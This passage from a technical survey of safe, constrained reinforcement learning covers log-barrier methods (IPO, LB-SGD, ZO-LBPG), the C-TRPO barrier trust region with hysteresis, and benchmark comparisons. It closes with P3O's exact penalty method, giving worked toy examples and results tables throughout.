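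Raising t moves the balance point closer to the limit. The solutions for all values of t form the central path, which ends at the constrained optimum. The classical barrier method follows this path in stages. It solves the problem for a modest t, multiplies t by a constant factor, typically 10 or 20, and solves again, starting from the previous solution.

### IPO: a barrier added to PPO

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought this idea to constrained reinforcement learning. Interior-point policy optimisation adds one logarithm per constraint to PPO's clipped objective:

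L_PPO(θ) + (1/t)·Σᵢ log(dᵢ − J_Cᵢ(θ))

Each iteration collects trajectories, estimates the advantages and costs, and takes a gradient step with a fixed learning rate. IPO does not invert a Fisher matrix or solve a subproblem that could be infeasible, and adding a constraint only requires adding another logarithmic term. It can also handle limits on the average cost per step, which CPO cannot, according to Liu and colleagues.

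### How much reward the barrier gives up

Suppose the task is to maximise a single parameter θ subject to θ ≤ 1. The barrier objective is θ + log(1 − θ)/t, and its derivative, 1 − 1/(t(1 − θ)), is zero at θ = 1 − 1/t. The barrier therefore moves the optimum inside the boundary by 1/t. With t = 20, the optimum is 0.95 instead of 1.

Liu and colleagues prove that with n constraints the shortfall is at most n/t. (They write m/t, but here m is the margin.) In outline:

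1. At the barrier optimum θ*, the gradient is zero, so g = Σ λᵢbᵢ with λᵢ = 1/(t·mᵢ).
2. The Lagrangian J + Σ λᵢmᵢ with these multipliers also has zero gradient at θ*, so θ* maximises it.
3. Each product λᵢmᵢ equals 1/t at θ*, so the maximum of the Lagrangian is J(θ*) + n/t.
4. For any feasible policy the products are zero or positive, so its reward is no higher than its Lagrangian. The best feasible reward therefore can't exceed J(θ*) + n/t.

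The theorem explicitly assumes that the optimal policy is strictly feasible, meaning that it has a positive margin on every constraint. Step 2 also requires the Lagrangian to be concave, because otherwise a zero gradient does not guarantee a maximum. The Lagrangian is concave in the convex problems that Boyd and Vandenberghe treat, but not for neural networks.

The bound can fail badly without convexity. Suppose a robot has only two policies. The first has a reward of 1 and a margin of 10⁻⁹, and the second has a reward of 0 and a margin of 1. With t = 20, the barrier objective is −0.04 for the first and 0 for the second. The barrier method therefore selects the second policy and loses 1 unit of reward, although the bound is 0.05. If the robot could choose between the policies at random before each episode, the problem would be convex. The best mixture would then use the first policy 95% of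 the time, and the bound would hold.

The theorem also measures the shortfall in PPO's clipped surrogate, so it applies to the optimisation problem for a single update. It doesn't compare the final policy with the best policy for the whole task.

### Why a barrier alone is not safe

In the one-parameter problem with t = 20, the gradient at θ = 0.9 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A step size of 0.3 moves θ by 0.15, to 1.05, where the logarithm is undefined. Gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current point, so a long enough step crosses the barrier.

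Worse, a program that keeps using the derivative formula at 1.05 gets a gradient of 1 + 1 = 2, which pushes θ further out. The negative margin makes the multiplier negative, so cost enters the update with the same sign as reward.

IPO's published algorithm has no safeguard against this. Its learning rate is fixed, and PPO's clipping discourages large changes in action probabilities but does not do the same for cost.

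A policy that starts outside the limit has the same problem from the first update. Classical interior-point methods handle this in a separate first phase. Boyd and Vandenberghe's basic version minimises a number s subject to J_Cᵢ − dᵢ ≤ s for every constraint. This phase can start from any policy, because s can be as large as necessary. Once s is below zero, the policy is strictly inside every limit and the barrier method can begin. If the smallest possible s is positive, no policy meets all the limits.

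With one constraint, the first phase lowers cost, so it can stall in the same ways as CPO's recovery step. With several constraints, the result also depends on how one combines the violations. Boyd and Vandenberghe give an example with 100 contradictory linear inequalities in 50 variables. Minimising the largest violation satisfied 39 of them, while minimising the sum of violations satisfied 79.

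IPO has no first phase, although at least one of its experiments needed one. In Point-Gather, a randomly initialised policy collects about 0.8 bombs per episode, but the limit in the main experiment was 0.1. Liu and colleagues' implementation presumably had a rule for negative margins that their pseudocode omits. Later methods define a finite penalty for policies beyond the limit.

### IPO's experiments

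Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and PDO, using ten random seeds for every experiment. They rebuilt PDO, the Lagrangian method from the original CPO experiments, on PPO's clipped objective. The constraint limits were 0.1 in Point-Gather, 5 in Point-Circle and 50 in HalfCheetah-Safe, where a two-legged robot earns reward for running but has a speed limit of 1.

On all three tasks, IPO ended with more reward and less cost than CPO, though CPO converged faster. PDO matched IPO's final policy in Point-Gather, but its performance varied more during training. PDO did worst in Point-Circle and had the lowest reward in HalfCheetah-Safe. Liu and colleagues attribute the Point-Circle result to a poorly chosen initial multiplier and learning rate. IPO also met two limits at once in versions of Point-Gather with two kinds of harmful object.

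They found t easier to tune than PDO's settings. A larger t slowed convergence and gave both more reward and more cost, so a binary search can find the largest t that still meets the limit. But each trial is a training run, and a run with too large a t may break the limit. The search is therefore suitable for a simulator but not for a robot that must stay safe while it learns.

A further test loosened the Point-Gather limit to 1 bomb per episode, which the random policy already met. CPO and IPO then earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts, TRPO and PPO. CPO's average rose to about 1 bomb per episode, while IPO's fell to about 0.25.

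### Is stopping short a virtue or a bias?

In the loosened test, CPO's cost of 1 and IPO's cost of 0.25 are equally acceptable under the constrained problem. Most designers would still prefer IPO's policy, which collected a quarter as many bombs for a similar reward.

The barrier produces this result because it leaves the largest margin where doing so sacrifices the least reward. At its optimum the margin is 1/(tλ), where λ is the reward gained per unit of margin given up. Bombs bring no reward, so avoiding them sacrifices little and the margin is large. The toy robot gives up 0.6 units of reward for each unit of margin, so its margin is smaller. In either case, if the problem is convex, the total loss of reward is at most 1/t per constraint.

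When reward and cost conflict, the shortfall is a bias that more training at the same t won't remove. Lee, Yang and Park (2026), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, study a logarithmic barrier in a related setting, the linear program for a decision problem without cost limits. They prove lower and upper bounds on the error, both proportional to the barrier's weight, 1/t. Classical interior-point methods reduce the bias by raising t in stages, but IPO keeps t fixed. *Embedding Safety into RL* puts the barrier in the trust region instead of the objective.

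Stopping short of the limit also protects against noisy cost estimates, but the barrier doesn't adjust the margin to the amount of noise. Suppose we estimate the toy robot's cost at the barrier optimum from 50 episodes. The estimate reaches or exceeds the limit in about 0.7% of batches when t = 1 and the margin is 1.67, but in nearly half of them when t = 20 and the margin is 0.08. Whenever this happens, the logarithm of the estimated margin is undefined, even though the policy is safe.

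### Step sizes that cannot cross the limit

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the barrier safe by controlling the step. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, follows a noisy estimate of the barrier gradient but restricts the length of each step to

m / (2w + √(S·m))

Here w is the rate at which cost changes in the direction of the update, and S is an upper bound on the cost's curvature, which is how quickly that rate changes. A step of length s raises cost by at most ws + Ss²/2. If the step obeys the rule, this is at most m/2, half the margin, so a policy that starts inside the limit stays inside.

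In the one-parameter problem, w = 1 and S = 0. From θ = 0.9 the step can be at most 0.05 long, which would take θ to 0.95 instead of 1.05.

LB-SGD also limits the step size to the inverse of the barrier objective's curvature, so that the step doesn't overshoot the peak. This curvature grows like 1/m² near the limit. For a linear cost and reward, the bound on the curvature is 8w²/(t·m²), which is 40 at θ = 0.9. The step size is then 0.025, and θ moves only to 0.9125. After 10 updates θ reaches 0.943, and it takes 24 to get within 0.001 of the barrier optimum.

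With noisy data, LB-SGD replaces m with the lower end of its confidence interval and w with the upper end. If the batch is too small to show that the margin is positive, no step is provably safe.

The guaranteed version of CPO's update also permits smaller changes as the margin shrinks. With that update, however, maximising reward moves the policy towards the limit, where it can hardly change. LB-SGD's barrier pushes the policy back before the margin becomes that small.

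### What the guarantee assumes

Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every policy in the run is feasible. They also prove that the margin never falls below a fixed fraction of 1/t, though this fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. The main assumptions are:

- The algorithm starts from a known policy with a strictly positive margin on every constraint.
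- The reward and costs have bounded slope and curvature, and the algorithm knows the bounds.
- The noise in the estimates has light tails and a known bound on its size.
- Wherever the policy is close to one or more limits, some direction leads away from all of them at once, at a rate of at least ℓ.

The last condition is an extended form of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification. It rules out the case where the robot is close to its limits on both speed and lateness, and slowing down always makes it later. An example in Ni and Kamgarpour's *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that without this condition, the margin can shrink to the order of e⁻ᵗ. With t = 20, that is about two billionths, far too small to measure.

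A problem with a single constraint can violate this condition, although Usmanova and colleagues write that such a problem satisfies it by definition. The condition also requires the cost gradient to have a norm of at least ℓ near the limit, and the gradient can be smaller than that in a region where a robot's behaviour barely affects cost.

The assumption that the policy starts safe is the most restrictive in practice. The proof doesn't cover a policy that starts outside the limit, so LB-SGD can't replace a recovery method and can only be used once the policy is inside.

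### The price in samples

Most of the extra data goes into measuring the margin. The barrier gradient contains b/(t·m), so an error e in the margin changes it by about |b|·e/(t·m²). Near the limit, m can be of order 1/t, and the change is then of order t·e. The target for the barrier gradient is order 1/t, so e has to be of order 1/t². The error of an average falls as the inverse square root of the number of samples, so each update needs on the order of t⁴ samples.

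The total also depends on the number of updates. For general nonconvex problems, the method of Usmanova and colleagues takes about t³ updates. Since the accuracy ε is proportional to 1/t, the total is of order ε⁻⁷. The method finds only a point where no small change helps much. Without safety requirements, the theoretical minimum for finding such a point is of order ε⁻⁴, so they attribute the extra factor of ε⁻³ to the safety requirements.

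Ni and Kamgarpour improve on this for constrained Markov decision processes by proving that LB-SGD gets close to the best policy overall with about ε⁻⁶ samples. Their proof also assumes that the policy class is rich enough to approximate the advantages of actions well, and that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix H stays above a fixed positive number. They show that as common softmax policies become deterministic, they violate the condition on H. For the toy robot, H = p(1 − p), which goes to zero as the robot stops taking the shortcut.

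LB-SGD is most comparable to C-NPG-PDA, a primal-dual method that also learns without a simulator. C-NPG-PDA needs about ε⁻⁴ samples for a permitted error of ε, so halving the error multiplies its sample requirement by 16, compared with 64 for LB-SGD. However, C-NPG-PDA's guarantee covers only the average violation over training.

These rates describe how the data requirement grows, but the full bound is far too large for choosing a batch size. With one constraint, Ni and Kamgarpour's bound includes the factors ℓ⁻⁶ and (1 − γ)⁻²², and the second is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99. Nobody knows how much of this is unavoidable, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave a lower bound for safe exploration as an open problem.

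General-purpose curvature bounds also shorten the steps. For the toy robot with γ = 0.99 and episodes that never end, the discounted cost is 100p and the equivalent limit is 2.5. Ni and Kamgarpour's formula gives a curvature bound S of 12,500, while the true maximum is about 9.6. At p = 0.02, the formula's value limits the step in log-odds to 0.006. The true curvature would allow 0.08, and CPO would take a step of 0.255. LB-SGD's step is this short mostly because the curvature bound is loose.

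In Ni and Kamgarpour's gridworld experiments, IPO also kept every policy safe, but only after they had tuned its step size by hand. LB-SGD computed its step sizes from data instead. As the theory predicts, it needed more samples per update near the constraint limit.

### LB-SGD on simulated robots

Before LB-SGD, most methods for safe learning with unknown constraints used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to every objective and constraint. This becomes slow as the number of parameters grows. On a test problem with 20 parameters, the Bayesian method LineBO took 1,038 seconds and LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds. LineBO also tended to get stuck at the constraint boundary, where few of the directions it samples are both safe and useful.

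Usmanova and colleagues then tried LB-SGD on Safety Gym with LAMBDA, an agent that learns a model of its environment from camera images and whose policy has about 588,400 parameters. To get a safe starting policy, they first trained the agent on an easier task with a larger goal area. They confirmed that this policy was safe but not very effective on the harder task, and continued training there with five seeds for each of the three robots.

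With LB-SGD, the agent stayed within the limit after the switch. With LAMBDA's original augmented Lagrangian, cost rose quickly on all three robots because the multiplier had to adapt to the new task. CPO, trained separately on each task, ended over the limit in every case. LB-SGD's final reward was slightly lower than the augmented Lagrangian's.

This is encouraging evidence for the method, but it doesn't test the theorem, because LAMBDA's learned model gives biased cost estimates and Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their noise assumptions don't hold. For numerical stability, they also replace any estimated margin below a small number a with a. Below a, the barrier therefore acts as an ordinary penalty with a fixed multiplier of 1/(t·a), which pushes an unsafe policy back towards the safe set but without a proven guarantee.

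### Barriers with human feedback

A recent extension handles tasks where nobody can write down the reward or the cost. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train language models to be helpful while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, learns only from yes-or-no judgements. It estimates the policy's margin above the threshold from raters' judgements of whether each response is harmless enough. It estimates the gradients from raters' comparisons between responses from the current policy and responses from slightly altered copies of it.

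Raters also see the altered copies' responses, which creates a risk that LB-SGD's guarantee for Markov decision processes does not cover. Chen and colleagues therefore keep each alteration small enough to use up at most half of the guaranteed minimum margin. They prove that, with high probability, the copies are as feasible as the main policies. The method still needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ trajectories, but each requires many judgements, which raises the number of human answers to order ε⁻⁸.

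The experiments compared ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method on a small synthetic problem with three constraints, using ten seeds, and on the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using three seeds.

| Test | Primal-dual: policies over a limit | Primal-dual: worst margin | ZO-LBPG: policies over a limit | ZO-LBPG: worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, low noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0% | +0.052 |
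| Synthetic, high noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0% | +0.048 |
| Language model | 43.5% | −0.51 | 0% | +0.025 |

The barrier again led to lower reward, raising the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method raised it to 2.94. The primal-dual method's unsafe policies explain only part of this gap, because its feasible policies still averaged 2.86. The rest probably comes from ZO-LBPG's short steps and the margin it keeps from the constraint boundary.

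The experiment also indicates how many judgements it can take to certify every step. Chen and colleagues simulated the raters with existing reward and cost models. With 256 raters per question and 300 updates, each run used about 157 million judgements, even though only eight parameters of the language model were trained.

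## C-TRPO: building the constraint into the trust region

A logarithmic barrier in the objective keeps a policy inside its cost limit, but training then converges to a policy worse than the best feasible one. Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), which Milosevic and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, leaves the objective unchanged and puts the barrier into the measure of distance between policies, so that a policy near the limit counts as far away and a policy beyond it counts as infinitely far.

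### A distance that grows near the limit

The construction relies on Bregman divergences, which turn a convex function φ into a kind of distance:

D(x‖y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y)

This is the gap at x between the curve φ and the tangent line drawn at y. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents, so the gap is positive unless x = y. If φ(x) = x², the gap is the squared distance (x − y)². Swapping x and y generally changes the gap.

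TRPO's average KL divergence is also a Bregman divergence. It comes from the function Σ ρ(s,a) log π(a|s), the negative entropy of the policy's actions, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. C-TRPO adds a convex function of the margin to this entropy. With one constraint, the distance from the current policy π_k to a new policy π becomes:

D_C = D_KL + β·D_φ(m_k‖m)

Here m_k and m are the margins of π_k and π, and β > 0 is the weight of the barrier. (It is unrelated to the β in CPO's guaranteed update.) Each further constraint adds another term of the same kind. For φ(x) = −log x, the barrier part works out as:

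D_φ(m_k‖m) = m_k/m − 1 − log(m_k/m)

It is zero if the margin stays the same, 0.31 if the margin halves and 94 if the margin falls to a hundredth of its old value. It goes to infinity as m goes to zero, so a trust region D_C ≤ δ contains only policies with a positive margin, however large δ is. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, a single update can use up at most 12.9% of the margin. The toy robot, with a cost of 20 and a limit of 25, could then raise its cost to at most 20.6.

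An algorithm that started from a safe policy and solved this trust-region problem exactly would produce only safe policies. No algorithm can solve it exactly, because D_C depends on the true cost of policies that have not been run.

### Why the optimum stays where it is

A barrier in the objective has a nonzero slope at the current policy, so it pushes the policy away from the limit. C-TRPO instead puts the barrier in the distance that defines the trust region. This adds no push, because the distance from a policy to itself is zero and has zero slope there. As long as some small change would raise reward, the trust region contains a better policy, and C-TRPO keeps updating.

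The toy robot stopped at a cost of 23.3 when its objective included a barrier of strength t = 1. The exact C-TRPO update instead uses up about 13% of the remaining margin each time, so the robot's cost is about 24.9 after 30 updates and continues towards 25.

In continuous time, this process has a close connection to the classical barrier method. As the steps become very small, C-TRPO turns into a natural-gradient flow, which Milosevic and colleagues call the constrained natural policy gradient (C-NPG):

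dθ/dt = H_C⁻¹g, with H_C = H + βφ″(m)·bbᵀ

The added term makes movement along the cost gradient more expensive as the margin shrinks. Near the limit, with φ = −log and β = 1, the toy robot's margin shrinks at a rate of 0.6m², so that after time t it is

m = 1/(0.6t + 1/m₀)

where m₀ is the starting margin. This never reaches zero. A barrier of strength t in the objective would give a margin of 1/(0.6t), which is almost the same once t is large. The flow thus passes through nearly the same policies as a classical barrier method that keeps raising t, but nobody has to choose a schedule for t. In a follow-up, Milosevic and colleagues describe this as following the central path, and build a PPO variant on the idea.

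### What the theorems assume

Milosevic and colleagues prove that a flow that starts strictly inside the limits stays inside them, and that its reward converges to the highest that any feasible policy can earn. If several policies are optimal, the flow converges to the one closest to the starting policy as measured by D_C. No other optimal policy sits exactly at fewer limits.

Both proofs move the problem into occupancy space, where the safe set is convex. *Hessian Riemannian gradient flows in convex programming* (2018) supplies a general theory for gradient flows on convex sets whose geometry comes from a function like this one. The main requirement is that the function's slope becomes infinite at the boundary. Both −log x and x·log x meet it. (The C-TRPO theorems ask for φ′ to go to +∞ at zero margin. For both functions it goes to −∞, but the proofs only use the fact that the slope is unbounded.)

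The move to occupancy space requires finite sets of states and actions, and every policy must visit every state with positive probability. The parametrisation must also be "regular", meaning that it can represent every policy and that every small change of policy corresponds to some small change of parameters. A table of softmax probabilities qualifies, but a neural network of ordinary size generally doesn't, because it can't represent every policy. The flow also uses exact values of g, b, H and m.

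Of these conditions, continuous time may be the least troublesome. The exact trust region is safe for steps of any size, so only the convergence result depends on small steps. Estimation error is a bigger problem, and Milosevic and colleagues leave its finite-sample analysis to future work.

### The update that runs in practice

To get something computable, C-TRPO replaces the new policy's margin with a prediction. Let m now be the current margin and a the rise in cost that the usual surrogate predicts. The barrier term becomes:

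D̄_φ = φ(m − a) − φ(m) + φ′(m)·a

This version also swaps the order of the two policies, putting the new one first. For −log this makes little difference. A full step can now use up 13.5% of the margin instead of 12.9%, and the term still goes to infinity as a approaches m.

Milosevic and colleagues chose x·log x because it did better in their experiments. With this function, the exact term goes to infinity as the policy approaches the limit, but the surrogate term rises only to m, the current margin, and becomes infinite beyond the limit. From a margin of 0.01, with β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the exact trust region always leaves at least 16% of the margin, while the surrogate lets the policy use all of it if the KL divergence is negligible.

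C-TRPO then makes the same approximations as TRPO, a straight line for reward and a quadratic for distance. The curvature of the surrogate distance is exactly the H_C of the flow, so a single quadratic constraint replaces CPO's combination of an ellipsoid and a plane. With k = βφ″(m), r = gᵀH⁻¹b and v = bᵀH⁻¹b, the step points along

H⁻¹(g − λb), where λ = kr/(1 + kv)

Far from the limit, k is close to zero and the update follows the plain TRPO direction. As the margin shrinks, k grows and λ approaches r/v, which cancels the predicted change in cost and leaves a step parallel to the limit.

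The two-parameter running example, in which only the first parameter affects cost, shows how C-TRPO differs from CPO. This time the policy starts inside the limit, and the C-TRPO steps use −log and β = 1.

| Margin | CPO step | C-TRPO step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.120, 0.160) | (0.119, 0.160) |
| 1 | (0.120, 0.160) | (0.066, 0.177) |
| 0.3 | (0.120, 0.160) | (0.012, 0.196) |
| 0.1 | (0.100, 0.173) | (0.001, 0.199) |

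CPO takes full steps toward higher reward and changes direction only when the next step would cross the constraint limit. C-TRPO starts changing direction much earlier, so it improves reward more slowly. At a margin of 0.3, its predicted gain in reward is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for CPO.

According to Milosevic and colleagues, the C-TRPO update approaches CPO's as β goes to zero. This holds for the surrogate trust region, which grows to fill CPO's, but not for the quadratic step, which becomes TRPO's because H_C becomes H. A line search can shorten a TRPO step that would cross the limit, but it can't turn the step to run alongside the limit as CPO does.

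### How far one step can go

The left side of the quadratic constraint ½xᵀH_C x ≤ δ is the sum of ½xᵀHx and ½βφ″(m)(bᵀx)². Neither term can be negative, so the second is at most δ. The predicted change in cost, bᵀx, is therefore at most √(2δ/(βφ″(m))) in absolute value.

For φ(x) = −log x, φ″(m) = 1/m². With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the largest predicted rise is √0.02·m, or about 14% of the margin, so no step can reach the limit even in the quadratic approximation. Because the predicted rise shrinks in proportion to the margin, C-TRPO also limits the linearisation and state-shift errors that took CPO over the limit. In the two-gate robot example, the CPO update from a cost of 0.2025 overshot the limit of 0.25. From the same policy, C-TRPO with −log would stop at a true cost of about 0.209.

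For x·log x, φ″(m) = 1/m and the largest predicted rise is √(2δm), which exceeds the margin when m is below 2δ, or 0.02. The predicted overshoot is at most δ/2, or 0.005, and whether that matters depends on the units of cost. The −log barrier depends only on the ratio of a to m, so the units don't affect it, but the x·log x barrier becomes weaker when cost is expressed per step instead of per episode.

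When the toy robot's cost is 20 per 1,000-step episode, its margin measured per episode is 5 and its predicted rise is at most 0.32, so the barrier is strict. Measured per step, the margin is 0.005, and the barrier alone would permit a rise of 0.01, which is 10 per episode and twice the margin. The KL term reduces the predicted rise to 8.9 per episode, but the robot's true cost after the full update step would be 31.2.

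The scale of the costs is ambiguous. Milosevic and colleagues define returns with a factor of 1 − γ, which puts costs on a per-step scale, but the benchmark limit of 25 is a total over an episode. As a per-step average, that limit is 0.025, and the margin is below 0.02 whenever the episode cost is above 5. Anyone who reuses β = 1 with x·log x should check which scale the code uses.

The line search corrects the overshoot in either case. It evaluates the surrogate distance itself, not the quadratic, and shortens the step until the distance is at most δ. Any step with a predicted cost above the limit has an infinite distance, so the search rejects it. If each trial step is 80% as long as the last, the toy robot's search rejects four steps and accepts the fifth, which has a cost of 24.0. The search shortens the step but doesn't change its direction, which still points too much towards the limit.

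An accepted step can still break the limit, since the search only checks predictions. Milosevic and colleagues give a worst-case bound like CPO's, with δ replaced by δ − β·D̄_φ, the part of the trust region that the barrier term leaves for KL divergence. This bound is never worse than CPO's, but it is still not much use. In the earlier example, where CPO's bound allowed an excess of 140, the new bound allows 99 if the barrier term takes half of δ, which is almost the largest cost possible.

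### Sticking to the limit, and hysteresis

The barrier is undefined outside the limit, so C-TRPO falls back on CPO's recovery steps. A randomly initialised policy may need many of them. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that C-TRPO "can get stuck at the constraint surface" when a run starts unsafe.

If recovery ends as soon as the cost is at or below the limit, the policy may enter the safe set with almost no margin. If the cost gradient in the running example is small, at b = (0.01, 0), each recovery step lowers cost by 0.002, so the margin on entry is at most 0.002. With so little margin, the barrier allows only very small changes in cost per update.

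The quadratic approximation restricts decreases in cost as tightly as increases. With −log and δ = 0.01, a policy with a margin of 0.01 can change its predicted cost by only 0.0014 in either direction. Getting back to a margin of 1 would take 35 updates, even if each one increased the margin as much as the trust region allows. The update's objective includes only reward, so it doesn't favour a larger margin.

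The policy should still be able to move along the limit, but the limit is usually curved. Suppose a step of length s along it raises cost by s²/2. A full step of length 0.2 raises cost by 0.02, which exceeds a margin of 0.01, and the line search has to cut the step to about 0.06. At a margin of 0.0001, it cuts the step to about 0.006. The policy hardly moves, even though it isn't at an optimum.

C-TRPO uses hysteresis, which also keeps a thermostat from constantly switching on and off. Once a policy exceeds the cost limit, recovery continues until its cost falls to a set fraction of the limit, which was 80% in the experiments. With a limit of d = 25, normal updates resume once the cost is 20 or less, leaving a margin of at least 5, and continue until the cost next exceeds 25.

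This adds recovery updates that don't optimise reward, even though the policy already meets the limit. When the cost gradient is steep, the rule may make no difference. A single full recovery step takes the toy robot from a cost of 26 to about 11, well below the target of 20. When the gradient is flat, the last 20% can take a long time.

Noise can also trigger a recovery when the policy is already safe. If the toy robot's true cost is 24.3, a batch of 50 episodes has about a 15% chance of averaging above 25. C-TRPO then starts a recovery, and because of hysteresis the robot has to climb back from a much lower cost. So although the theory has no bias, the practical algorithm probably spends much of its time some way below the limit.

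### The comparison with nine algorithms

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on four locomotion and four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The nine were CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, IPO, the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, PPO with a PID multiplier, a projection method called CUP, and P3O, which penalises predicted violations. Each method ran with five seeds per task, and each run lasted 10 million steps with a limit of 25. C-TRPO used x·log x with β = 1 throughout.

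They aggregated the results with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. By that measure, C-TRPO finished below the limit with a return close to those of the best methods, while CPO and CUP finished above it. The Lagrangian version of TRPO also finished below the limit but had a much higher cost regret, the sum of all violations during training. C-TRPO's regret was similar to PCPO's and higher than P3O's.

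The results for individual tasks are less uniform. Each cell below gives the final return, the final cost and the cost regret.

| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 / 18.8 / 244 | 3,107 / 25.1 / 1,324 | 1,710 / 17.7 / 251 | 3,123 / 21.2 / 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 / 20.0 / 105 | 2,824 / 23.1 / 1,142 | 1,228 / 17.0 / 81 | 3,020 / 27.0 / 228 |
| Humanoid | 5,513 / 12.2 / 186 | 5,570 / 16.2 / 117 | 4,632 / 9.4 / 56 | 5,492 / 4.2 / 0 |
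| Hopper | 1,669 / 20.4 / 1,056 | 1,696 / 25.7 / 3,568 | 1,285 / 27.8 / 1,423 | 1,634 / 14.6 / 14 |
| RacecarCircle | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1,466 | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2,247 | 6.9 / 15.8 / 4,060 | 0.9 / 13.1 / 1,368 |
| PointGoal | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2,460 | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2,532 | 18.8 / 28.9 / 2,674 | 5.7 / 17.1 / 1,215 |
| PointPush | 0.9 / 27.1 / 2,626 | 0.7 / 28.9 / 2,701 | 1.3 / 20.3 / 1,825 | 0.7 / 14.1 / 832 |
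| CarButton | 1.0 / 36.8 / 6,300 | 1.1 / 33.5 / 6,067 | 0.1 / 41.4 / 7,334 | 0.2 / 40.9 / 12,134 |

On Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, C-TRPO had 70% to 91% less regret than CPO, at almost the same return. On PointGoal, PointPush and CarButton, its regret was within 4% of CPO's and it finished over the limit. The starting policy may explain the difference. The locomotion tasks limit speed, and a robot with random controls hardly moves, so it probably starts safe and the barrier can work from the beginning. In the navigation tasks, a random policy is more likely to start over the limit, where C-TRPO and CPO take the same recovery steps.

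P3O had lower regret than C-TRPO on six of the eight tasks. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to the wide margin P3O keeps, which lowers its reward. That explanation fits RacecarCircle and PointGoal, where P3O earned far less, but not Ant, Humanoid or Hopper, where it came within about 2% of C-TRPO's return or beat it, with almost no violations. For locomotion tasks like these, P3O looks like the better choice. PCPO had lower regret than C-TRPO on three tasks. On PointPush it also had higher return and lower final cost, but on Ant and HalfCheetah it earned only about half of C-TRPO's return.

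### Barrier or hysteresis?

Since hysteresis alone would make CPO more cautious, Milosevic and colleagues ran both CPO and C-TRPO with and without it. Hysteresis made both algorithms safer and slightly lowered C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower regret than CPO with it, so the new trust region accounts for part of the improvement.

They tested the settings on the Ant task. Raising β up to 1 made training safer without reducing return, but higher values reduced return, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL divergence. They also added random noise to the cost critic's estimates. More noise increased regret and slightly lowered the final return. This fits the theory, since a barrier can only act on the algorithm's estimate of the margin.

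### Tests by other groups, and a limit of zero

The independent experiments for *CSPO* show a similar split between locomotion and navigation. C-TRPO finished below the limit on all five locomotion tasks but above it on three of four navigation tasks (CarGoal, CarButton and PointButton), where CPO had a lower cost and a higher return. On the fourth, PointGoal, C-TRPO met the limit with a cost of 24.8, whereas its original result was 29.6. The follow-up by Milosevic and colleagues lists 23.3 for the same task, so differences of a few units of cost between methods with five seeds may not mean much.

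*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the cost limit to zero, arguing that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. This is about the hardest case for C-TRPO. Costs are never negative, so no policy can have a positive margin, and there is no interior where the barrier is defined. Hysteresis doesn't help, because 80% of the limit is also zero. C-TRPO therefore takes recovery steps whenever a batch contains any cost.

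After 20 million steps, C-TRPO's average reward was negative on five of seven tasks. On Hopper, its average reward was 4, compared with 880 for CPO. In the Car Circle task, Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient, which was mostly around 90° or more for both C-TRPO and CPO. They interpret this as a sign of long periods in recovery. C-TRPO was safe in a narrow sense, with 88% of PointGoal episodes incurring no cost, but its policies were of little use for the task.

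Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, has no separate recovery phase. Each update targets a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction within the trust region, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. SB-TRPO earned positive reward on all seven tasks, but only 68% of its PointGoal episodes were free of cost. Wagner and colleagues also tried giving the existing methods a cost limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, those methods used the allowance and became less safe, with little extra reward.

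## Penalties that still work after the limit is broken

C-TRPO's barrier is undefined for a policy over the cost limit, so the algorithm needs CPO's recovery step there. A penalty on violation can have a finite value and a usable slope for every policy. The penalty is zero within the limit, so the update follows the reward gradient alone. Once the policy exceeds the limit, the penalty adds a term that lowers cost, and the reward gradient stays in the update. The algorithm needs no test for an admissible step and no separate recovery mode, but someone has to choose the penalty's weight.

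### P3O's exact penalty

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the algorithm P3O on this idea. If a is the rise in cost that the surrogate predicts for a new policy, the predicted violation is c + a, and P3O maximises

surrogate reward − κ·max(0, c + a)

Here κ is the penalty's weight (unrelated to the κ in Canary's probability limit). Each additional constraint adds another term. P3O clips the probability ratios in both the reward and the cost estimates, as PPO does for reward, and trains the network with ordinary gradient steps.

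The penalty is called exact because a finite weight leaves the constrained optimum unchanged. To see why, let J* be the best feasible reward and λ* the optimal multiplier. If the constrained optimum also maximises the Lagrangian, every policy satisfies J(π) − λ*c(π) ≤ J*. Subtracting (κ − λ*)c(π) from both sides gives, for any policy over the limit:

J(π) − κc(π) ≤ J* − (κ − λ*)c(π)

If κ > λ*, the right side is below J* for every unsafe policy, so every unsafe policy scores worse than the constrained optimum. The penalty is zero for safe policies, so the best safe policy has the highest penalised score. With several constraints, κ has to exceed the largest multiplier.

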